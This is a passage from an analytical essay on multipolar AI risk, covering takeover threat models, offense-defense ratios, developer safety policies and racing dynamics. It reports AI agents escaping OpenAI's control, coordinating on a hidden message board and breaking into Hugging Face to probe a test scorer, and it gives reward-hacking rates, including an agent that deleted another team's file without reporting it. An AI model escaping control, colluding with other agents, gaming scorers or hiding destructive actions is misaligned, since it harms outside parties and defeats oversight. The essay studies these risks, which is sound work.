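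*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* says it is plausible that an unsafe system would attempt a takeover despite poor odds, for instance because it expected its developer to replace it within months. A series of early failed attempts would support the good-apple argument, because people would learn about the danger while they could still contain it. If unsafe systems behaved well until they were strong enough to succeed, there would be no such warning.

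Defending everyone would be much harder than warning them. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that good systems would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios. Attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the good systems enough to let them act freely, and the defenders may lack resources. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve this. One of the extreme remedies he considers is a friendly AI system that nobody, including its developer, could correct or shut down.

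Both apple arguments can be partly right. One defender of several projects thought the good-apple argument was much stronger at present, but that the balance could easily reverse once AI can design weapons that could end the world. The same person later judged two projects probably better than one, but also better than six. Invented figures can reproduce that judgement. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of losing control of its system and, separately, a 70% chance of producing a defence that anyone can use. If at least one developer produces such a defence, it works 90% of the time.

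| Developers | Some system escapes | No defence works | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 37% | 1.85% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 18% | 1.76% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 12% | 1.77% |
| 6 | 26.5% | 10% | 2.67% |

The second developer roughly doubles the chance of an escape but halves the chance that no defence works. By the sixth, somebody almost certainly has a defence already, so another developer adds little except another possible escape. If the defence were less reliable, it would be best to have only one developer, whereas a perfect defence would favour having many.

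### Influence follows resources

In the arguments so far, one system can determine what happens. Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, describes a world in which no system has that much power. Suppose unsafe AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%, with the help of AI that does what they want. Christiano assumes that for any strategy the unsafe AI could use to gain influence over the distant future, a group of people with similar resources could "steal" it, meaning use an equivalent one. If the people are divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unsafe AI, all 100 parties can do equally well, so people can expect to end up with 99% of the influence.

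If developer $i$'s system commands resources $r_i$, the share of influence that people keep is

$$S = \frac{\text{total } r_i \text{ of the safe systems}}{\text{total } r_i \text{ of all the systems}}.$$

This is a total-effort rule in which the loss depends on the size of the unsafe developers, not on how many developers there are. Suppose five developers' systems command 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the resources. If only the smallest developer's system is unsafe, people lose 5% of the influence. If only the largest developer's system is unsafe, they lose 40%. Under the urn argument, both cases would be equally disastrous. A regulator who believed Christiano's argument would therefore spend more effort on a large developer that is fairly careful than on a small newcomer that is reckless.

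Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail, but he considers it a good enough approximation to work with. He thinks the most important failure is that people may not be able to build safe AI as capable as the unsafe kind, in which case they could not copy its strategies.

Several other failures favour whoever has less to lose. An AI system that doesn't care about human life could threaten to release a plague, and people couldn't make an equivalent threat. A group with 1% of the resources might threaten to destroy the world unless it received half. People also want things other than influence over the distant future. If they devote a tenth of their resources to that influence while an unsafe AI with 1% of all resources devotes everything, the AI's share of the resources devoted to it is about 9%. But a large majority doesn't have to copy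 a minority's strategies, because it can often stop the minority.

In a comment on Christiano's essay, Wei Dai suggests that matching unsafe AI is better seen as a goal than as an assumption. If the goal is too hard, or if achieving it would not give people most of what they want, he thinks it would make more sense to seek a lead big enough to prevent unsafe AI from arising, or to get governments to coordinate. Doubts about Christiano's argument therefore strengthen the case for a dominant leader or fewer draws.

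### Whether attack is cheaper than defence

Much of the disagreement comes down to the relative price of attack and defence. Let $u$ be the share of resources that unsafe systems hold, and suppose that each unit spent on attack counts for as much as $a$ units spent on defence. A formula that economists often use for contests gives the unsafe systems a chance of winning of

$$\frac{au}{au + (1-u)}.$$

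If unsafe systems hold 1% of the resources, the results are:

| Units of defence needed to match one unit of attack ($a$) | Chance that the unsafe systems win |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 91% |

When $a$ is 1, the chance of winning equals the share of resources, as Christiano's argument suggests. When $a$ is 1,000, one small unsafe system is nearly enough for disaster. If defence had the same thousandfold advantage, safe systems with only 1% of the resources would win 91% of the time, so one safe system would nearly always be enough to prevent disaster.

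A supporter of the urn argument guessed that technologies such as engineered pathogens favour attackers by perhaps less than 1,000 to 1, but definitely by more than 1 to 1. In this example, that range puts the risk between 1% and 91%. Exercises that pit attackers against defenders with known budgets could narrow it by measuring how much more the defenders have to spend.

The ratio would probably differ from one field to another. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* judges that biology strongly favours attackers today, but calls its estimates speculative and reaches no conclusion on the overall balance. Excellent computer security would help little if an escaped system could win with a pathogen instead.

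The same essay recommends several imperfect layers of defence. If a system had to get past three independent layers that each missed a fifth of attacks, it would succeed less than 1% of the time. A route that avoided two of the layers would raise that to 20%.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped OpenAI's control while the company was testing them on hacking problems. They broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI and two independent research firms published their findings on August 26 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

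OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on a shared message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents later joined the attack, which lasted several days. Its main purpose seems to have been to find out how the test's automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

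Hugging Face had no part in the test, yet its security depended on how carefully OpenAI ran it. The incident confirms that one developer's lapse can harm outsiders, but not that any such lapse would be catastrophic for everyone. On Anarchia, one low dyke floods the whole island, whereas this lapse harmed one other company. To threaten everybody, the agents would have needed aims well beyond a test score, computing power that nobody could take away, and the ability to defeat everyone who tried to stop them.

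The incident also doesn't prove that people could stop a more capable system. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to gather information for the group. Together, the agents achieved things that none could have achieved alone. This matters for Christiano's argument because one of the failures he lists is that AI systems may coordinate more easily than people do. It also matters for the urn argument because 1,200 agents from one developer were clearly not 1,200 independent draws.

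METR's account covers only part of what happened. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and focused on July 7 to July 13. They did not investigate earlier incidents during training or the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own systems.

The failure happened at a leading developer, not a careless latecomer. In a letter that Mowshowitz reproduces, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote that internal reviews at Anthropic and Meta had found that their models had escaped control too. Three such lapses without a catastrophe are some evidence against the urn argument for present systems. If each lapse had carried a 50% chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through all three would have been 12.5%. But if each had carried a 5% chance, it would have been 86%, so the record doesn't rule out a risk of that size, which would still be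 far too high.

The break-in was also a warning, much as the good-apple argument would predict, though it came from a failure rather than a careful experiment. Mowshowitz writes that many people became far more alarmed and that OpenAI deliberately slowed its development. He adds that OpenAI had for months trained models that had access to the message board, and detected this access only after the attack. If the agents had not attacked outsiders, the warning might have come much later.

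### How often models cheat

The systems in the urn differ widely, even when they come from the same company. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. It covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

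| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

One of Google's models cheated almost eight times as often as another. A regulator who assigned each company a single risk level would miss this difference, and closing a company would remove its best models along with its worst. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot, which their developers can't withdraw, were also among the worst, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

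The rates depend heavily on the test. In July, The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reported results from the AI Security Institute, which ran each model 475 times on cyber tasks. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%, a much narrower range than Gray Swan's. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute concluded that this behaviour depends substantially on training methods, not just on capability. That is encouraging, because it means developers can change it.

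None of these rates is a probability of catastrophe. Even at 0.8% per run, the chance of at least one case of cheating in 100 runs is 55%. Agents carry out vastly more than 100 tasks a day, so if a single act of cheating were enough to cause a catastrophe, one would have happened already. The rates also don't account for how much each model is used. A model that cheats in 0.8% of a million runs does so 8,000 times, more often than one that cheats in 62.8% of 10,000 runs.

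The results may still be relevant to graver dangers. Cawley (2026) relays the view that cheating on low-stakes tasks is a bad sign for situations where more is at stake. InternetUA mentions research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. A high rate of cheating is therefore a reason to distrust a model.

A low rate is weaker evidence of safety. The company with the best score is the one whose agents broke into Hugging Face five months earlier. A capable system with dangerous aims might also do everyday work honestly, because cheating would gain it little and could lead its developer to retrain it.

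## Safety research and defence: where one success can serve everyone

If one developer finds a training method that stops its models from cheating, other developers can use it without rediscovering it. The same is true of a vaccine design or a fix for a software flaw. Discovery is therefore close to a best-shot problem. If five independent teams each have a 20% chance of finding a method that works, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-0.8^5$, or 67%. With ten teams it is 89%.

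### What the 67% assumes

The calculation assumes that each new team brings its own money. If five teams share one budget, each may have much less than a 20% chance of success. Suppose the experiments need so much computing power that a team with a fifth of the budget has only a 3% chance. The five teams together then have a 14% chance, which is worse than the 20% chance of one team with all the money. Splitting the budget does less harm in work that needs little equipment, such as mathematics.

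The teams must also try different approaches. Suppose there are ten plausible approaches, two of which would work. If five teams each pick one at random, the chance that at least one team picks a good one is 67%. Giving each team a different approach raises the chance to 78%. If all five pick the same fashionable approach, it is 20%, the same as for a single team. A single project could assign a different approach to each team, while rival companies that hide their plans from each other could not. But the project's director might put all five teams on a favourite idea, and then nobody outside the project would be trying anything else.

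A discovery that stays secret protects only its owner. If each of the five teams shared a working method only half the time, the chance that everyone gets one would fall from 67% to 41%. Blomquist and colleagues note that some safety measures advance AI capabilities or depend on advanced capabilities to work. Even a company willing to share such a measure may spread the dangerous capability by doing so.

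Finally, people have to be able to recognise a success. A programmer can test whether a repair closes a software flaw, but a method that seems to make an AI system safe may only have trained it to behave well in tests. Suppose each of five teams independently has an 8% chance of mistakenly announcing that its method works. The chance of at least one false success is then 34%, and developers in a hurry might adopt the faulty method.

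### From a discovery to protection

Finding a fix for a software flaw follows the best-shot rule, because one fix is enough. Installing it follows the total-effort rule, because each person who installs it adds some protection. Where one missed installation exposes everyone, the weakest-link rule applies instead. A flaw in Ghost, a free program for running blogs and newsletters, went through these stages in 2026.

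Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic used the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 to look for flaws in Ghost, a program for running websites. He chose Ghost because nobody had found a critical flaw in it that an outsider could exploit without logging in. According to the security blog HackingPassion, Claude found one in ninety minutes and used it to extract the key that gives an administrator control of a site. Anthropic told Ghost's developers, who released a fix in February. The same search and fix were enough for every site that used Ghost.

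The owners of more than 100,000 sites then had to install the repair, and many did not. From early May, the Chinese security company Qianxin saw attackers using the flaw to take over sites and plant malicious code in their articles. SecurityWeek's *Ghost CMS Vulnerability Exploited to Hack Over 700 Websites* reports that the victims included Harvard, Oxford and the search company DuckDuckGo. Qianxin warned many of the owners, but few replied.

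One neglected blog did not expose the other sites, so the damage grew roughly with the number of owners who did nothing. If 99% of them had installed the repair, about 1,000 sites would still have been open to attack. A company network can be harder to protect, since an intruder may need only one vulnerable machine to reach the rest. If each of 1,000 machines has a 99.9% chance of being repaired, the chance that all of them are is only 37%.

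A repair can even increase the danger to people who don't install it. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the flaw was. Google reported in November 2026 that hackers were using AI to do this.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. It expected others to have models as good at hacking before long and wanted defenders to have a head start. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

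After a month, the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, according to the company's first update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and repaired 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that by October, Anthropic put the total found between April and July at 129,000 or more. That figure comes from a survey of some of the partners and counts all flaws found, whether or not they were repaired.

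Repair has been much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) lists 37,966 possible flaws that its models had found by November 2. It had reported 5,087 of them to the software's maintainers, who had repaired 629 of those (12%). Anthropic adds that many users may not have installed these repairs. Some maintainers had already asked the company in May to slow down because they could not keep up.

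Patrick Garrity gives a harsher account in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). In Anthropic's public list of individual findings, he counted only 217 marked as fixed, 15 more than in September. The two totals differ, but on either count maintainers had not yet fixed most of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Garrity also counted about 1,650 duplicates, and he had warned that other people would find and fix flaws while the reports waited. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many reports duplicated other findings by the company itself. If so, a single organisation can waste effort duplicating work, just as rivals can.

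Attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that Garrity traced to Anthropic. He takes this as evidence that the company exaggerated the danger. It could also mean that defenders fixed the worst flaws in time, or that attackers haven't yet learned of them. One of the two is the Ghost flaw, which attackers used on a large scale only after the fix was public.

How much of this depended on the restricted model is also unclear. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research organisation Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview came out about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

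Epoch AI could not tell whether Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but spending on the search for flaws had also risen sharply. A security company claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier flatly denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models.

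If Epoch AI is right, defenders could have done much of the searching with public models and more money, while attackers would have gained a good deal from an unrestricted release. The restriction may therefore have helped more by keeping the model from attackers than by giving it to defenders. Defenders still gained something, because a model that can build a working attack can also check that a flaw is real, which saves some time for the people who read the reports.

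### Patches that break things

Faster installation would have protected many of the Ghost sites, but rushing also carries risks. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US aviation authority and the National Security Agency within a week. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports that the government and the companies had found no sign that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft also ruled out AI as the cause of its outage.

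The NSA's outage does have a link to AI. In October, AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs websites around the world, and officials urged everyone to update. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed the outage on the resulting repairs, because some systems did "not come back up" afterwards. The agency mentioned only routine maintenance. Clayton's explanation is plausible, but it accounts for only one of several outages.

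An organisation therefore has to weigh the risk of an outage from patching early against the risk of an attack while it tests the patch. Suppose a patch has a 4% chance of causing an outage if installed immediately and a 1% chance after ten days of testing. If a successful attack would do ten times as much harm as an outage, testing is worth the delay only if the chance of a successful attack during those ten days is below 0.3%. AI that helps attackers exploit a newly published flaw within hours makes the delay harder to justify. AI can write patches too, but these can introduce new flaws, so someone still has to check them.

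### The case for helping every defender

Glasswing's partners were mostly large organisations. Advocates of wide access want defensive tools to also reach people such as the owner of a small Ghost site. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc. This means speeding up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over others, such as secure software, clean indoor air and early detection of epidemics. He fears concentrated power as well as dangerous AI, so he prefers defences that people can use without relying on a central authority.

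*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that restricting a capability becomes less feasible as more developers acquire it, and that restrictions also block useful applications. The paper therefore recommends reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread, by helping people avoid harmful uses, defend against them and repair the damage. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also want a broad set of defences, of which making AI systems themselves safe is only one. They consider resilience the most neglected part and want it to become central.

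Wide access suits the search for software flaws particularly well, because many defenders can search different programs at once and the people who can fix the flaws have the tool themselves. Anthropic released one such tool to business customers in a public trial, and in the first three weeks they used it with a publicly available Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws. They were faster than the open-source projects largely because they were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for a volunteer.

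Kapoor and colleagues also expect human and organisational change to determine how fast AI transforms society. That is reassuring about some dangers, but it means defences will be adopted slowly too. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* says that in safety-critical fields the use of AI lags decades behind its invention, partly because a tool that tests well may fail in practice. One system for detecting sepsis missed two-thirds of cases once hospitals used it. A criminal can use a new attack the day it works, before a hospital has finished the careful testing that a new defence rightly requires.

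### When spreading a capability helps defenders

Suppose that attackers take ten months on average to find a flaw and two more to build an attack, while defenders take ten months to find it and two more to repair it and get the repair installed. Each side is then equally likely to finish first. Now suppose that a new AI model makes it ten times as fast to find flaws and build attacks, but does nothing to speed up repair and installation. Attackers need only 1.2 months on average and defenders need 3. The table shows the chance that attackers finish first, and repeats the calculation for software that takes nine months to repair and update. (It assumes that neither side's chance of finishing in the next month depends on how long it has already been working.)

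| Time to repair and install | Before the new model | Everyone gets it at once | Defenders get it six months early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 50% | 71% | 24% |
| 9 months | 61% | 89% | 60% |

Giving everyone the model at once raises the risk in both rows, even though it helps attackers and defenders find flaws equally quickly. A six-month head start for defenders halves the risk when repairs are quick, but barely makes up for the attackers' later gains when repairs are slow. The low share of flaws repaired therefore matters more to Glasswing's success than the large number found.

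More generally, let $\alpha$ be the rate at which attackers succeed and $\delta$ the rate at which defenders complete their protection. The chance that attackers finish first is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\delta}.$$

If spreading a capability multiplies $\alpha$ by $A$ and $\delta$ by $D$, the risk falls only if $D > A$. The capability has to speed up the whole defence, including installation, by more than it speeds up the attack. In the first row of the table, $A$ is 10 and $D$ is only 4. If AI could also make repair and installation ten times as fast, $D$ would rise to 10 and spreading the model would not change the risk.

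A head start can make up for an unfavourable ratio, but it lasts only until the first rival releases a comparable model without strong safeguards. If each of four rivals has an independent 25% chance of doing so within six months, there is a 68% chance that at least one will. So additional developers may help find flaws sooner but also leave less time to repair them.

Engineered pathogens are the hardest case for wide access. One vaccine design can serve everyone, as one software repair can, but finding the design faster may save little time. Moderna's scientists settled on the sequence for their Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, but testing and production took most of the next eleven months. AI that designs vaccines instantly would leave $D$ close to 1 unless it also sped up testing and production. If the same AI made it several times easier to build a pathogen,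 wide access to that AI would favour attackers by a wide margin. Attackers could also choose among many pathogens, each of which might need its own vaccine.

Coverage is somewhat easier to achieve against a disease than in a company network. If each infected person would infect three others, immunising two-thirds of the population is enough to stop the disease spreading, provided the vaccine prevents infection. But people have to receive the vaccine before the disease reaches them, so defences that work against unidentified pathogens are valuable. Air filters, protective masks and germ-killing lamps can be in place before an attack. They also meet the condition easily, because an air filter gives almost no help to someone who wants to make a virus.

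## Why one developer's pause or safeguards depend on the others

A head start for defenders lasts only until the first rival catches up, so no developer can lengthen it alone. Attempts to slow AI down have the same limitation, because the world faces a dangerous capability as soon as the fastest developer reaches it. This makes restraint close to a weakest-link good, because the party that holds back least determines how much time everyone gets.

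Suppose that an American company would reach some dangerous capability in 12 months, an American rival in 14 and a Chinese developer in 21. (The figures are invented.)

| Who delays by a year | Month in which the capability first exists | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12 | None |
| The rival only | 12 | None |
| The leader only | 14 | 2 months |
| Both American companies | 21 | 9 months |
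| All three | 24 | 12 months |

The leader gives up a year of progress to gain the world two months. With more developers, a lone pause would usually gain even less time. If each developer's arrival date is equally likely to fall anywhere in the next 60 months, two developers would arrive 20 months apart on average. With five, the first would arrive after 10 months on average and the second 10 months later, so the capability would come sooner and a pause by the leader would gain half as much time.

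The table treats the three developers as independent, but followers often learn from the leader. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, forecasters at the nonprofit AI Futures Project, point out in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have weaker models to distil and less to steal. If a 12-month delay by the two American companies slowed the Chinese developer by six months, the Chinese developer would arrive in month 27, and the American delay would gain the full 12 months.

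### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its rivals did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, from February 2026. It now argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

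In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) also gives more practical reasons. Tests for dangerous biological knowledge had become ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Governments had acted slowly. Some of the protections Anthropic would eventually need, such as RAND's level 5 security, were beyond what any company could achieve alone.

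Whether a careful developer's pause can backfire depends on how one system's failure affects everyone. In the earlier example, a careful developer has a 10% chance of building an unsafe system, a careless one has a 50% chance, and the careful one is 80% likely to finish first. If the first system decides the outcome, the risk is 18%. If a pause halves the careful developer's own risk to 5% but lowers its chance of finishing first to 70%, the total risk rises slightly, to 18.5%. If its chance of finishing first falls only to 75%, the total drops to about 16%. But if one unsafe system is enough for disaster, the order doesn't matter, and the pause reduces the risk from 55% to 52.5%.

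Anthropic's argument is therefore strongest for a short race with a single winner. It is much weaker if every additional unsafe system adds to the danger, because then a developer always helps by making its own system safer.

### Three commitments that depend on competitors

The new policy keeps some promises to delay, but most of them depend on what competitors do. These promises cover "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

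- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does.
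- If one competitor adopts a clearly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these commitments requires a delay when several developers are close together and at least one is careless. That situation is the policy's main concern, and it may well be the usual one. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in cases the commitments don't cover.

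The second commitment resembles the best strategy for students in the Texas experiments, which was to choose 7 if everyone else would. It can keep careful developers careful, but it can't get them to start taking precautions, because two developers that each wait for strong evidence of the other's precautions may wait forever. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a commitment applies, and hopes other developers will demonstrate their precautions in ways outsiders can check.

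The policy also makes it somewhat harder for Anthropic to use rivals as an excuse. If it goes ahead with a risky model partly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it must describe how its protections compare with theirs, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and report what it did to alert the public and press for regulation. When the comparison plays a major role, the chief executive can't approve the decision without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the board. But the people who carry out these checks are connected to the company, and the checks apply only once Anthropic itself has judged the industry's risk to be high.

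### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's equivalent clause, published in April 2025, lets it lower its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared. The Preparedness Framework, which contains the clause, was still the foundation of the company's approach to the gravest risks in May 2026, according to OpenAI (2026).

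The conditions prevent an immediate collapse to the lowest standard but allow a gradual one. If five developers all had this clause, the second could relax its safeguards to just above the first's, the third to just above the second's, and so on. Each would stay more protective than the rival it was reacting to and could truthfully say that it had added little to the total risk.

Google DeepMind (2025) called the security of frontier models a "collective-action problem" because one developer's protections are worth much less to society if the rest of the field doesn't adopt them. Google also said at the time that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The latest listed version of its Frontier Safety Framework, 3.1 (April 2026), still describes safety as a global public good.

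All three companies have recognized the same problem, but they respond to it differently. A careless rival can release OpenAI from a requirement, whereas for Anthropic it mainly means that a promise to delay doesn't take effect. In both cases, the least careful developer influences what the others require of themselves, as Varian's model would predict.

### A six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay of at least six weeks. He says the company wanted time to protect the weights better and to improve the model's alignment,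 meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay achieves much less. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low.

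The gap between six weeks and three days exists mainly because Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff can keep improving training methods and running smaller experiments, so a run that starts in January should benefit from six more weeks of discoveries. The next model arrives late but is probably better than the November version would have been, which makes up for much of the lost time.

The group's model tracks "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better methods. To estimate how much of it full automation of coding would need, the forecasters measure how far AI already speeds up software engineers beyond their normal pace, work out how long that excess takes to double, and extend the trend (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, for instance, the excess is 0.5, and after one doubling they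 would be twice as fast.

The forecasts behind the estimate are also aggressive. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed progress substantially. They relied partly on METR's estimate that Anthropic was advancing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anyone who doubts these inputs has reason to doubt the precision of "two to three days", but the qualitative point still holds because it follows from the research continuing.

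Neither number measures whether the delay was worthwhile. If Anthropic needed six weeks to secure the weights, the protection will be in place when the model exists, even if the next dangerous capability arrives only three days later. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*), which may matter more than the dates.

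### How a race erodes precautions

Developers might cut corners even if they all feared a catastrophe. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple model in which $n$ teams race to build the first powerful AI.

Each team's ability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and $\mu$, and each team chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus $s$, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system is safe with probability $s$. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at $1-e$ and a disaster at 0. Here $e$ measures enmity, and at $e=1$ a team is indifferent between a rival's safe victory and a disaster.

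First suppose that nobody knows anyone's ability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same $s$, and each has a $1/n$ chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, it raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $es$ to it, so the cut gains it $\varepsilon es/\mu$. The cut also makes its own system less safe, which matters only if it wins and so costs it $\varepsilon/n$. The teams stop cutting when the two are equal:

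$$s = \frac{\mu}{ne}$$

or at full safety, if this exceeds 1. Doubling the number of teams halves safety, and so does doubling their enmity.

If everyone knows everyone's ability and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$, the runner-up can overtake a leader with safety $s$ by cutting its own safety to just below $s-\Delta$. Its payoff would then be $s-\Delta$, compared with $(1-e)s$ if it lets the leader win. The leader can therefore hold its position only if its safety is no higher than $\Delta/e$. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, that limit is 0.4. A smaller lead lowers the limit and makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually makes the race closer.

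The table gives the average chance of disaster when $\mu=1$, meaning that a team gains as much by dropping all precautions as it would by going from least able to most able.

| Teams | $e=1$, abilities unknown | $e=1$, abilities public | $e=0.5$, abilities unknown | $e=0.5$, abilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 42% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 33% | 53% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 60% | 67% |

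More teams raise the risk in every column, and public knowledge raises it in every row. But more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters far more than precautions. With $\mu=8$ and $e=0.5$, the risk is about 1.2% for two teams and 0.1% for five. This happens because the best of five teams is likely to be more able than the best of two, and a very able team can win without cutting corners.

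Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later found that public knowledge of teams' abilities is not always harmful. Teams race harder when they learn they are evenly matched, but may relax when they learn they are far apart. If only the winner's precautions matter, it is safest for abilities to be unknown, as in the original model. If the loser's carelessness can also do a lot of damage, public knowledge may be safer. People who expect the first powerful system to decide the outcome should therefore worry most about the number of developers and the publicity around their abilities.

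These models cover what teams know about each other's capabilities, not their precautions. A rival can use a published benchmark score to judge how close the race is, whereas an audit of precautions can reassure it that it will not lose by being careful. The models also assume a single winner and leave out customers, courts and governments, so their percentages are not forecasts. They do identify a way to reduce risk besides changing the number of teams. Anything that makes a rival's success less unwelcome, such as a binding agreement to share the benefits, lowers $e$ and leaves every team more room for safety.

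### When competition rewards safety

Anthropic hoped that its original policy would start a race to the top, in which companies compete for staff and customers by being more responsible. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and some companies introduced classifiers like Anthropic's to guard against biological misuse. Anthropic also credits voluntary frameworks with influencing laws in California, New York and the European Union.

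When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei says he asks them to explain that choice to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

In a Varian-style model of five developers, A to E, E is the least motivated to invest in safety. If more safety brought E better recruits and new customers, E would choose more of it without being forced, just as it would if safety tools were cheaper. The other four could then raise their safety too.

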